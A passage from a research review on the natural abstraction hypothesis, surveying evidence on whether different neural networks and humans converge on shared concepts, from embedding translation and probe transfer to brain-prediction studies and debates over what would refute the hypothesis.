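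If vec2vec had found a universal arrangement of meanings, it should have generalised better to medicine, although even its worst medical translations were better than random guessing. In a separate test on the same records, the ten disease descriptions closest to a translated embedding included a correct one for 9 to 36% of patients, again excluding pairs built on BERT. When a single model embedded both the records and the descriptions, the figure was 76 to 100%.

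Training was also unstable. In a test on a pair of unrelated models, only three of 15 seeds reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time, and the main results come from the best of several runs. It was therefore unclear whether the embeddings or the training method caused the difficulty.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) largely settled this question with a simpler method. It groups each model's embeddings into about 20 clusters, then pairs clusters across the two models so that the similarities among one model's clusters match those among the other's as closely as possible. The paired cluster centres serve as anchors for relative representations, which provide rough matches between passages. The method then fits a rotation to these matches, improves the matches, and repeats. The final map is linear and nearly a rotation.

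On the same 20 combinations, Dar's method found the correct match 96 to 100% of the time. It used about 26,000 embeddings per model and ran in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Results hardly varied over three runs, although one pair needed more clusters and still failed occasionally. Dar did not repeat the medical or CLIP tests, so we don't know whether the simpler map generalises better.

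The two arrangements don't have to be identical for a translated embedding to pick out the right passage among thousands. After Dar subtracted each model's average embedding, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.49 to 0.71 with the correct ones. At a cosine of 0.5, the translated direction accounts for a quarter of the correct embedding's squared length. Much of each model's representation therefore remains untranslated.

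These results are still some of the best evidence for convergence, since the method used no information about which passages or clusters corresponded. But their scope is narrow, because all the models except CLIP are text-embedding models, designed to arrange passages by similarity of meaning, and both sets of passages came from the same collection.

### Moving activations and probes between language models

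Ordinary language models are a harder test because their inner layers don't have to arrange anything by angle. Suppose a researcher has fitted a linear map so that *h*_B ≈ *Mh*_A + *c*, where *h*_A and *h*_B are the two models' activations for the same text. This map can carry three kinds of object:

- A whole activation *h*_A becomes *Mh*_A + *c*.
- A steering direction **v**, which someone adds to A's activations to change its output, becomes *M***v** in B. The offset *c* cancels out.
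- A probe that reads B's activations with weights **w** can read A's with weights *M*ᵀ**w**, because **w**·(*Mh*_A) = (*M*ᵀ**w**)·*h*_A.

A probe can work even if the map is accurate only along the direction the probe reads. Replacing a whole activation in network B requires the map to be accurate in more directions, because B's later layers may use any part of the activation.

In one small experiment, a probe for sports news reached 97% accuracy when a linear map was used to transfer it between Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, compared with 98.6% for a probe trained directly on the target model. Between a Gemma and a Qwen model, the transferred sports probe was 71% accurate, and a sentiment probe did no better than chance. Usama and Chang likewise had little success transferring a probe that predicted whether a model would answer correctly. There is less evidence on steering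 directions, because Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred them only to check for differences between models.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) used a small non-linear network to translate whole activations between the middle layers of different models. For each of 20 new questions, the study checked whether the translated activation was closest to the target model's own activation for that question. This worked 45 to 50% of the time for three pairs of models that read text from left to right, compared with 5% by chance. For a fourth pair, whose target was the FLAN-T5 encoder, which reads in both directions, accuracy was at chance.

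The next experiment inserted the translated activation into the target model as it responded to the prompt "Answer:". If the transfer worked, the representation of the resulting text should be closest to that of the original question. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, this happened in 7 of 30 trials, and never when the inserted activation came from a different question. It never happened in the two pairs with Mistral-7B as the target, although translation into Mistral had looked just as good in the earlier test.

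The one success is weak evidence, since the 30 trials reused ten questions. It also seems to have transferred the general subject more than the precise meaning. A question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle, and one about bicycle wheels led to text about animals' legs. The failures are also hard to interpret. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests the choice of layer or the compression of Mistral's weights may have caused them. Inserting Mistral's own activation for the same question would show whether the procedure can work in that model.

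The study also compared 12 pairs of related words with 12 pairs of near-synonyms inside each model. Related words were clearly closer than chance throughout Qwen2 and Mistral, and less consistently in the other two models. Synonyms were reliably close only in Mistral. This suggests that some models organise words more by topic than by meaning, but the test did not involve translation, so it can't show whether topic or meaning transfers better. Mistral grouped synonyms most clearly, and it was also the model into which transfer failed.

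### Linear, flexible and family-only translation

When a linear map can translate between the representations of independently trained networks, the networks share information and encode it in a similar form. This is the most favourable outcome for the convergence claim, and the text-embedding results come closest to it. If the map is a rotation, the distances between representations also match. Like comparisons of geometry, neither result tests whether abstractions are discrete.

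If only a flexible map works, the networks may share an abstraction but encode it differently. One network might store the month as a number from 1 to 12 and another as a position on a circle. No linear map turns the number into a position on the circle, although a simple non-linear one does. This would still fit the theory of natural latents, but a flexible map may also compute the concept itself. Cárdenas Piepereit did not try a linear map, so the results don't establish that a flexible one is necessary.

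Translation that works only within a model family is the weakest support for the hypothesis. Related models may share training data, a tokenizer, an architecture or initial weights, any of which could explain why their abstractions match, rather than the structure of the world. The BERT-based embeddings that matched before translation are an extreme case. Failed translation between families doesn't refute the hypothesis, because differences in these factors can make a real correspondence harder to find. A more informative experiment would vary the factors one at a time, for example by training two architectures on identical text with the same tokenizer, and then compare linear and flexible maps on the same concepts.

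## Comparing network representations with human concepts

If one network's activations can be translated into another's, the two share something, but not necessarily a human concept. For example, image classifiers can agree on fragile patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore test human-compatibility separately, in three ways. They compare people's similarity judgments with the similarities in a network's representations, look for a simple map between network activations and brain recordings, and check whether people recognise what a network has learned.

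### The odd one out of three objects

Most similarity data come from a task in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced the method behind many later studies, gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk has more in common with wine than with a tomato.

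To find out what people base their choices on, researchers give each object *i* a list **x**ᵢ of non-negative numbers, one for each dimension, such as "food-related". The model says that people will judge *i* and *j* the most similar pair, and so reject *k*, with probability

exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) / [exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) + exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ₖ) + exp(**x**ⱼ·**x**ₖ)].

An algorithm adjusts the lists to predict people's choices as well as possible while keeping most of the numbers near zero. For example, suppose the first number represents food and the second represents drink, with tomato at (2, 0), milk at (1, 1), wine at (1, 2) and table at (0, 0). Given tomato, milk and table, the model predicts that people will reject table 79% of the time. Given tomato, milk and wine, it predicts that they will reject tomato 58% of the time.

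The largest human dataset has 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 everyday objects from the THINGS image collection. Researchers have extracted 66 dimensions from these choices, and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for them such as "animal-related", "tools or elongated", "red" and "valuable or precious".

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two AI models the same questions. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. The researchers then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's answers, a number they chose to match the human one.

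| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted from the 66 dimensions (chance is 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects sorted correctly into 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | |

The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy that can be expected, given that people disagree and a model may answer the same question differently each time. The human dimensions reach 95% of their ceiling, but random guessing would reach 50% of it. They cover 91% of the distance from chance to the ceiling, and both models' dimensions cover about 74%. These figures measure only how well 66 dimensions summarise each system's own choices.

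Nearly half of GPT-3.5's dimensions and nearly two thirds of Gemini's have a human counterpart (last row). The standard for a counterpart is loose, since two dimensions correlated at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. People also used dimensions that neither model did, such as "white", "red", "tubular" and "spherical". The models made finer distinctions among foods and animals, with separate dimensions for vegetables and livestock. People have the concept of a vegetable too, so the task can miss concepts that a system has but doesn't use to judge similarity.

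A model's answers may also be more human-like than its internal representations. Du and colleagues measured how closely the similarities implied by two open models' answers and activations matched human similarities. For Qwen2-VL, the correlation was 0.70 for answers and 0.42 for activations. The activations came only from the part of the model that processes images, which may explain some of the gap. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49.

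Language models do worst on visual distinctions. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a language model's representations to predict human choices in the THINGS dataset. Accuracy stayed below the noise ceiling of about 68%, and the representations diverged from human judgments on visual dimensions.

Agreement between models and people can also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), GPT-3's odd-one-out choices produced a map of concepts that explained 80% of the variance in a map based on people's choices. It explained 82% when the human map came from lists of features, and 69% when it came from ratings of pairs. But the structure of the language models' concepts changed with the method used to measure it, while the structure of people's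 concepts stayed much the same. A model's abstraction, in the sense of the NAH, should stay the same when the question changes.

### Category boundaries and typical members

Human categories have boundaries, and some members of a category are more typical than others. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested both properties on more than 40 language models, using ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s for 1,049 items in 34 categories.

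To compare category boundaries, the researchers grouped each model's word representations into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Every model scored above chance, and the average was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, simple word representations that predate large language models, did about as well as recent models.

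To test typicality, the study checked whether the models represented "robin" as more similar to "bird" than "penguin" was, and correlated such similarities with the human typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text from left to right, and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated categories best tended to do worse on typicality.

The models' categories match people's fairly well, but the models don't reproduce people's judgments of which members are most typical. This is a problem for a strict version of human-compatibility, in which a network's concept of a bird matches ours in detail. It matters less for the weaker claim that networks and people divide the world into roughly the same categories. Comparing the words "robin" and "bird" is also a crude measure of typicality, because the two words are used differently for reasons unrelated to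 birds.

Shani and colleagues draw a further conclusion, that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by

*L* = complexity + β × distortion,

with β = 1 in the main comparison. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. With eight items, two categories of four reveal 1 bit and four categories of two reveal 2 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its category. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters beat the human categories at every number of clusters tested. The researchers suggest that human categories look inefficient because they serve other purposes, such as flexible reasoning.

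However, the comparison is biased towards the models. Distortion depends on distances in a model's own representation, and k-means clustering is designed to make those distances small. Nobody chose the human categories to fit that space, so we'd expect them to score worse even if people compress just as much in their own representations. The typicality result doesn't have this problem and is better evidence of a real difference.

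### Which dimensions networks share with people

Vision models allow a more direct test of whether the features that different networks converge on are also compatible with human concepts. If networks converge because they learn the same structure in the world, the features they share should be more human-like than the features found in only one network.

The earlier *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) gave some reason for doubt. It simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices for an image network, each time treating the two images whose activations had the largest dot product as the most similar pair. The dimensions derived from these choices were mostly visual, such as colour or texture, whereas human dimensions are more often about what an object is.

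In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined 162 models. For each model, they calculated how similar its representations were for every pair among 22,248 THINGS photographs, then broke the table of similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions. They matched each model's dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model and averaged each dimension's agreement with its matches to get a universality score. The score is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match in every other model.

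Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated runs on the same model typically agreed at 0.84. For 1,059 of the dimensions, people then looked at the highest-scoring images and described what the images had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% reflected a shared object or concept, sometimes together with a similar appearance.

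The more universal half of each model's dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, at 42% accuracy versus 37% for the other half. Chance is 33% and the ceiling is about 67%, so the more universal half achieved roughly a quarter of the possible improvement over chance, and the other half about a tenth. When researchers trained nine models further to match human similarity judgments, eight also became more like the other models.

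These results support the hypothesis quite well, because the dimensions that looked alien to people were mostly the ones that other networks lacked. But the alien dimensions were no less important to the models, since removing one damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. Some alien dimensions may also be artefacts, because the method can't separate features that a network stores in superposition.

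The choice of images and models also makes agreement with people more likely. THINGS contains images of objects that people have names for, so a regularity that doesn't match our named categories is unlikely to show up clearly. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models were mostly built for tasks people find useful, and many learned from human labels or captions.

### Predicting brain activity

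Brain recordings don't depend on explicit judgments, which may reflect only part of what a person represents. Researchers usually record brain responses while people or animals look at photographs, then fit a linear map from a network's activations for the same photographs to those responses. They then test the map on photographs that weren't used to fit it.

Mahner and colleagues tested how well models predicted recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better (a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 models), and the universal half of each model's dimensions predicted them better than the other half.

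In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) worked in the opposite direction, predicting each dimension of a network from brain scans of eight people looking at 872 photographs. The dimensions were the principal components of each layer, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A dimension's universality was the median accuracy with which other networks predicted it. They analyzed more than 200,000 dimensions from networks that differed in seed, architecture or training task.

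Most dimensions were specific to one network and unrelated to the brain scans, but a small group was shared by many networks and easy to predict from the scans. Across all dimensions, the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity was 0.61 to 0.68, depending on the set of networks. This correlation arises partly because high-variance dimensions score high on both measures, and controlling for variance rank reduced it to between 0.29 and 0.40.

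Networks with random weights showed an even higher correlation, 0.84, so the correlation alone is not evidence that networks learn human-like features. The shared dimensions of trained networks were much more similar to the brain than those of untrained networks, which is stronger evidence. The 100 most universal dimensions in a late layer of trained networks grouped images of food, animals and sports. Similarities between images on these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with similarities between the images' captions, compared with 0.05 for untrained networks.

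A LessWrong post about the paper, also titled *universal dimensions of visual representation*, describes it as "among the strongest evidence yet" for the NAH. The study is relevant to both convergence and human-compatibility. But a dimension that is easy to predict from brain activity need not correspond to a single concept. Principal components often blend several features, so the study doesn't test whether people and networks use the same discrete set of concepts.

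### What an equal brain score leaves open

*When representations align* notes that vision transformers match human neural responses about as closely as convolutional networks do, even though the two process images quite differently. This could mean that both have learned what the brain represents, or that the score used to compare them with the brain can't detect how they differ.

Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions and found that its similarity to the visual cortex, measured by representational similarity analysis, stayed about the same or rose slightly. They conclude that the match depends on a small shared core. But the score can't show whether the removed dimensions were human-like, because removing them didn't lower it. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the brain spreads visual information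 over a very large number of dimensions, which different people share, and that methods focusing on the most prominent ones miss most of that information.

The method of comparison also changes the result. When Du and colleagues compared similarities between images, GPT-3.5's dimensions matched brain scans about 60% as well as the human dimensions, and Gemini's about 85% as well. When they fitted a map from the dimensions to each small region of the brain, the figures rose to about 90% and nearly 100%. A flexible fit can hide differences that comparing similarities would detect. Comparing similarities can still mislead when two properties always occur together in the test images.

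Researchers disagree about whether features must be shared across networks to resemble the brain's. The programme of CCN (2025), a computational neuroscience conference, included a debate on this question.

A more specific test is to look for the same abstract structure in human brains and neural networks. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) applied the parallelism score to brain scans and small networks. This score measures whether a distinction has the same direction in different contexts. People followed 64 combinations of a logical rule, a sensory rule and a rule about which finger to use. In the brain regions with significant results, parallelism averaged 0.22 for logical rules, 0.15 for sensory rules and 0.29 for finger rules. These averages are well below the maximum of 1 but above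 the scores from shuffled labels.

Networks that had first practised simpler tasks represented the rules in a more parallel way than networks that hadn't. Sensory rules became abstract in earlier layers and finger rules in later ones, similar to the order in the brain. The experiment shows that brains and networks can represent given concepts in a similar format. But because the researchers chose the rules and designed the practice tasks to teach them, it doesn't show that both would arrive at those concepts on their own.

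### Drawings that networks and people recognise

Another approach is to have a network produce something and see whether people understand it. An early example is *Shared Visual Abstractions* (White, 2019), which used image classifiers to guide a drawing program. The program randomly varied the position, thickness and colour of ink strokes and kept changes that made the classifiers more confident of a chosen label, such as "starfish" or "tick".

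White photographed a print of the tick drawing and ran the photograph through 13 classifiers, six of which had guided the drawing. The photograph scored very highly for "tick" on all 13. One of the other seven responded to it more strongly than to any of 50 real photographs of ticks. Twelve students then saw drawings for four labels (chicken, tripod, cabbage and starfish), and every student matched all four drawings to the correct labels.

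Someone matching the labels at random would get all four right once in 24 attempts, so luck can't explain the result. But the test was easy. The students chose from four given labels, so a drawing only had to look more like a starfish than like a cabbage, a chicken or a tripod. The drawings were also a small selection.

*The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks* (Singer, Seeliger and Hebart, 2020) tested recognition of 42 objects shown as photographs, line drawings and rough sketches. The 480 human participants recognised all three kinds almost perfectly, while a classifier trained on photographs did poorly on drawings and sketches. Its middle layers represented photographs and drawings similarly, but its later layers did not. Retraining the later layers on drawings largely fixed the problem for drawings, but not for sketches.

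The two studies are compatible because White's program searched for drawings that classifiers recognised, while Singer and colleagues used drawings that people had made for other people. Together they suggest that classifiers and people use some of the same cues to recognise objects, but that people can use a much wider range of cues.

### Concepts that people lacked

Most of these tests start with concepts that people already have. The NAH also implies that a capable learner can pick up a natural abstraction it has never used (claim 1c), so people should be able to learn good concepts from a machine. Chess offers a way to test this. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person.

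In 2023, Lisa Schut and other researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that could be new to people. They looked for directions that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from worse alternatives. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and if it seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

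This result is encouraging because neither the program's training data nor its objective came from human descriptions of chess. It also shows why a concept that people lack isn't necessarily evidence against the hypothesis, because under the hypothesis, different systems can use different subsets of the natural abstractions. However, the researchers had discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn, so the result is weak evidence about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could understand. Four players are also too few to establish whether they learned the concepts or just became better at anticipating AlphaZero's style.

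### From objects to values

Everyday objects may be an unusually easy case. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson et al., 2025) compared more than 200 networks with macaques, American adults and children, and the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia. The three tasks concerned the meaning of images, the regularity of shapes, and relations between items. On the more abstract tasks, the choices of both networks and monkeys diverged further from those of adults. The similarities between items in the networks' internal representations still partly matched those of every human group.

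The most important concepts for alignment are those that people's values depend on, such as harm, fairness or consent. A few dimensions in the object studies are partly evaluative, and one of these differed between people and a model. Du and colleagues found that people had separate "animal-related" and "disgusting" dimensions, whereas Gemini had a single "insect-related" dimension that corresponded to both. Gemini had grouped many of the same objects, but by what they were rather than by how people react to them. This is only one case, and Gemini may well represent disgust in ways that the task didn't reveal.

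Comparing word ratings comes closer to testing the hypothesis. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. According to an earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the ratings covered emotion, salience and mental imagery as well as the senses and movement. Ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed strongly with human ratings in the domains that don't involve the senses or movement, but less well in those that do. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the improvement was associated with its additional training on images.

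On this evidence, language models match people's ratings of a word's emotional qualities better than their ratings of how the thing looks or feels to touch. But a model can learn that "funeral" is unpleasant directly from what people write about funerals. Agreement on average ratings also doesn't show that the model has an internal concept of harm, or that it would apply the concept as people do in an unfamiliar case. Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI system's concepts match ours where it matters most, and neither object similarities nor emotion ratings test that directly. A better test would be to find where a network represents a concept such as consent, then check whether that representation still follows people's judgments when a small change in wording changes a detail that matters to them.

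## Other explanations of agreement, and what would count as disagreement

Two networks may agree because the world has compact summaries that any capable learner would find. But most of the networks in these comparisons also learned from overlapping text and photographs, with similar architectures and objectives, and researchers chose the inputs on which to compare them. Any of these factors could produce agreement without natural abstractions. To find out which ones matter, researchers change one and hold the others fixed.

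### Untrained networks as a baseline

Architecture looks like the easiest cause to isolate, because an untrained network has an architecture but has learned nothing. Usama and Chang compared their 14 trained language models with randomly initialised ones on the same 800 problems:

| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Average CKA between pairs | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Share of five nearest neighbours in common | 0.592 | 0.435 |

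Training made the models less similar on both scores. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes them diverge as each develops its own way of computing answers.

A raw CKA of 0.6 is poor evidence of convergence, because networks that have learned nothing can score higher. CKA's bias towards wide layers can't fully explain these scores, because neighbour overlap gives the same ordering. Unrelated representations would share only about 0.6% of their neighbours.

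The untrained networks don't completely isolate the effect of architecture, because they all received the same text. A network with random weights mixes the words it receives, so problems with similar wording tend to get similar activations in any such network. For example, "How many eggs are left?" and "How many legs are left?" may get almost the same activations. Training might move the activations for the first question closer to those for a question about loaves of bread. It could do this in two networks and still lower the CKA between them by making them differ in other ways. A better test would use sentences with the same meaning but no words in common, such as translations, and check whether trained networks agree on them more than untrained ones do.

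Comparisons of individual features give the opposite result. In Dravid and colleagues' pairs of Pythia models, far more neurons had a match after training than before. The models in those pairs differed only in their seed, whereas Usama and Chang compared models from different families, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But training could well make the overall geometry less similar while creating individual features that networks share, and claim 1b is about features.

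### Agreement on problems that models get wrong

Usama and Chang's models agreed most on the problems they failed, except in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters also agreed more on hard problems (CKA 0.901) than on easy ones (0.839). In four models without instruction tuning, CKA was 0.962 on problems they all failed and 0.827 on problems they all solved.

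Their explanation is that a model that can't tell which words matter may spread its attention evenly. Its activations would then approach an average of the whole text, which would look similar in any model. In the six models they checked, attention was more spread out on harder problems, but this is only a correlation. They suggest that mathematics differs because few methods give the right answer, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

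If models agreed because they had all captured the same structure in the world, we would expect them to agree most where they succeed. The result therefore fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, although Usama and Chang say that it limits the hypothesis rather than refuting it. The hard problems may also be worded more similarly, which could explain the result. Running the untrained models on hard and easy problems separately would help test this explanation.

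### Shared data and shared labels

Many large language models learn from the same sources, such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared training data on small networks. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied the share of training examples the two had in common from none to all, while keeping the amount of data fixed. CKA generally rose with the overlap for both image classifiers and small language models. It also rose on kinds of data that neither network had seen in training.

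Both networks in a pair learned from the same collection, even when they shared no examples. Their agreement shows that two samples from one source lead to similar representations. The NAH predicts this, but so does the view that the source itself determines what networks learn. A stricter test would train the networks on collections that different people made for different purposes, such as holiday photographs and footage from automatic wildlife cameras, and compare their representations of animals that appear in both.

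In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the images identical and changed only the labels. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. At the lowest level of task overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, the tasks shared one attribute; for example, one network might learn shape and digit and the other shape and colour. At the highest level, both learned shape, colour and digit. CKA rose with the overlap, so sharing more of a task can make networks more alike even when the images stay the same.

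But the tasks also became more detailed, from 8 or 10 classes at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. More detailed labels might make networks more alike regardless of overlap. Adding a pair of networks that both learn only shape would separate the two effects, because their tasks would overlap completely but have only 8 classes.

Li and colleagues report that the mutual information between overlap and CKA was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared labels and 0.747 when both increased together. These numbers measure how well overlap predicts CKA. They don't show which kind of overlap raises CKA more, and the experiments used different images and networks.

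A low CKA between a network that classifies shapes and one that classifies digits isn't evidence against the NAH. Both attributes could be natural abstractions, with each network using the one its task requires. A more informative test would check whether the networks represent shape, digit and colour separately or as blends that vary with the task.

### Different objectives and training methods

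Shi and colleagues worked out what a change of objective does in a simplified setting. Two networks learn to distinguish genuine pairs of inputs from random ones, but with different formulas for scoring their errors. With unlimited data, if the first network places two inputs at a squared distance *D*, the second places them at

2(1 − e^(−*D*/2*t*)),

where *t* is a constant. If *t* is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 4 in the first network become about 1.26 and 1.96 in the second. The order stays the same, so the networks agree on every input's nearest neighbours. The proportions change, so their CKA stays below 1 however much data they receive.

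Shi and colleagues tested whether a difference in scale explains why real models agree on neighbours but not on distances, by trying to convert vision models' distances into language models' distances. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line typically explained only a further 0.04 to 0.12% of the mismatch. Most of the disagreement was therefore about which inputs are closer together, which a difference in scale can't explain.

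They also studied a simple linear network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. With ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs of runs from different starting weights at each sample size met their standards for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. When they added a penalty on large weights, runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. The penalty is a training choice unrelated to the structure of the data. Yet with enough data, every version kept nearly the same information about the input, and the runs without the penalty differed mainly in how they stretched it. Larger networks may be less sensitive to this choice, since all 96 pairs of image networks trained on 250,000 pictures agreed on neighbours even without the penalty.

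### The choice of test inputs

Agreement also depends on the inputs used to compare the networks. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) calculated the CKA between each pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. They then checked whether the pairs that looked most alike on one dataset also did on another.

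How well the pattern of similarity between models carried over from one dataset to another depended mainly on the training objective. It carried over best for models trained without labels, and less well for classifiers and for models trained on images with text. Architecture and size made little difference. Pairs of models with moderate similarity varied most between datasets, so two models might seem to have converged when compared on photographs of animals but not when compared on satellite images.

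The paper wasn't designed to test the NAH, but its method would suit such a test. Most evidence for convergence between images and text comes from photographs that people chose to take and describe. If agreement reflects the structure of the world, it should extend to other kinds of image on which the models perform well.

### Molecules, materials and stars

Models of atoms can rule out human wording as the cause. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models. Some take the 3D positions of atoms as input, some take strings of characters that encode a molecule's structure, and others take protein sequences or structures. The main score was a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models.

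Models that read strings agreed substantially with models that read 3D positions, despite the very different inputs. Protein models that read sequences and those that read structures agreed almost twice as closely as the best such pairs for small molecules. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones were more similar to the most accurate model.

Shared data probably explains part of this trend. Many of the models, including the most accurate one, had trained on the same large set of simulated materials. On familiar materials, models with the same training data but different architectures were more alike than models with the same architecture but different data.

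On unfamiliar molecules, models grouped by architecture instead. Nearly all of them performed poorly but represented the molecules in much the same way, which Edamadaka and colleagues interpret as a shared failure to capture important chemistry. Models of molecules, like language models, can therefore agree most on the inputs they handle worst. One exception among the successful models was accurate on small molecules but had little in common with the other accurate models, though another model did much better on a wider range of chemistry.

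*Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) also compared models, four that predict energies and forces between atoms, but found that their internal features differed significantly. It attributes this to the training target, which barely constrains those features, so a model could store the energy in one feature and fill the rest with unrelated details. At the layer where the models were most alike, reconstructing one model's features from another's gave an average error of 0.54 for a global reconstruction and 0.30 for a local one, where 0 would be perfect. The two studies included some of the same model families, but their results are compatible because models can agree on which structures are similar and still store many different details.

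In astronomy, *Gestalt* (2026) reports that separately trained models also converge. It combined their representations into a single model, which beat every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of the physical properties and shapes of astronomical objects. Adding more models, and more varied ones, improved the combined model. This is hard to reconcile with complete convergence, because identical models would add nothing to each other. It fits better with models that share some abstractions and differ in others.

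Agreement between scientific models doesn't guarantee that they are right either. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026), which concerns weather models, proposes checking whether a linear map connects a model's representation to known physical relationships, such as those involving pressure. This tests the model against the world instead of against another model, but people still choose the physical quantities and design the instruments and simulations that produce the data.

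### Which result would refute the hypothesis

If agreement has too many possible explanations, so does disagreement. *Abstractions are not Natural* asks when two systems with different abstractions would count as a refutation, and describes four excuses that a supporter could make:

- **Different senses:** a system with a black-and-white camera may have no concept of blue.
- **Different environments:** someone who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one.
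- **Different constraints:** a system with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for every situation, so it has less need for abstractions.
- **Different goals:** honeybees have a use for the dances that tell them where to find nectar, and most people don't.

If all four have to match, the hypothesis is close to the trivial claim that identical systems learn identical abstractions. One possible fix discussed in the post is to measure how different two systems are. The hypothesis might then be that small differences in goals cause only small differences in abstractions, and that only a very strange goal would produce very strange abstractions.

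In reply, Wentworth accepted only the second excuse without qualification. He agreed that systems need mostly the same environment, but said their senses can differ if they are capable enough. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet they developed concepts of both as their capabilities grew. He called a lack of convergence between systems with different goals or constraints "one of the most canonical things which would falsify NAH".

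He added the condition that the systems must both need and achieve general-purpose capabilities. He argues that a system can reason correctly with little computation only by using natural abstractions. It could simulate every particle instead, but that would take an enormous amount of computation. It could also use abstractions that don't fit the world, but then its predictions would be wrong. For narrower systems, the test is only whether they draw on the same discrete set of abstractions (claim 1b).

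This answer is reasonable, but the condition could become another way to dismiss counterexamples. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on planetary orbits, for example, different constraints led some networks to learn ellipses and others to learn something close to Newton's force. A supporter of the hypothesis can reply that a network that predicts only orbits isn't general-purpose, or that both abstractions belong to the natural set. To prevent this, researchers would have to say in advance how they will measure capability, and the measure can't depend on whether a system uses the expected abstractions.

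The phrase "most cognitive systems" causes a similar problem. If two networks fail to share an abstraction, a supporter can say the claim was only about most systems. Nobody has specified which systems count or how many would have to agree. A testable version might name a class of systems, such as image models above a certain accuracy on a range of tasks, and state what share of their features should match.

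### A game with no natural abstractions

The main example of different goals in *Abstractions are not Natural* is a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. One player scores for making the top half black and the bottom half white. The other scores for making the inner 4-by-4 square black and the outer rim white. Both players have the same senses and memory limits. The first would presumably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "inner square" and "outer rim".

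The example shows that goals can determine which concepts a system needs, but it is a poor test of the theory of natural latents. The game starts from a random grid. If each pixel is an independent coin toss, no part of the grid contains information about any other part. A natural latent would then have nothing to capture, so the theory doesn't predict that the players will share one. One commenter similarly argued that the halves and the square come from the players' goals, not from the grid. The commenter added that if both players used the same board, each would have a reason to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

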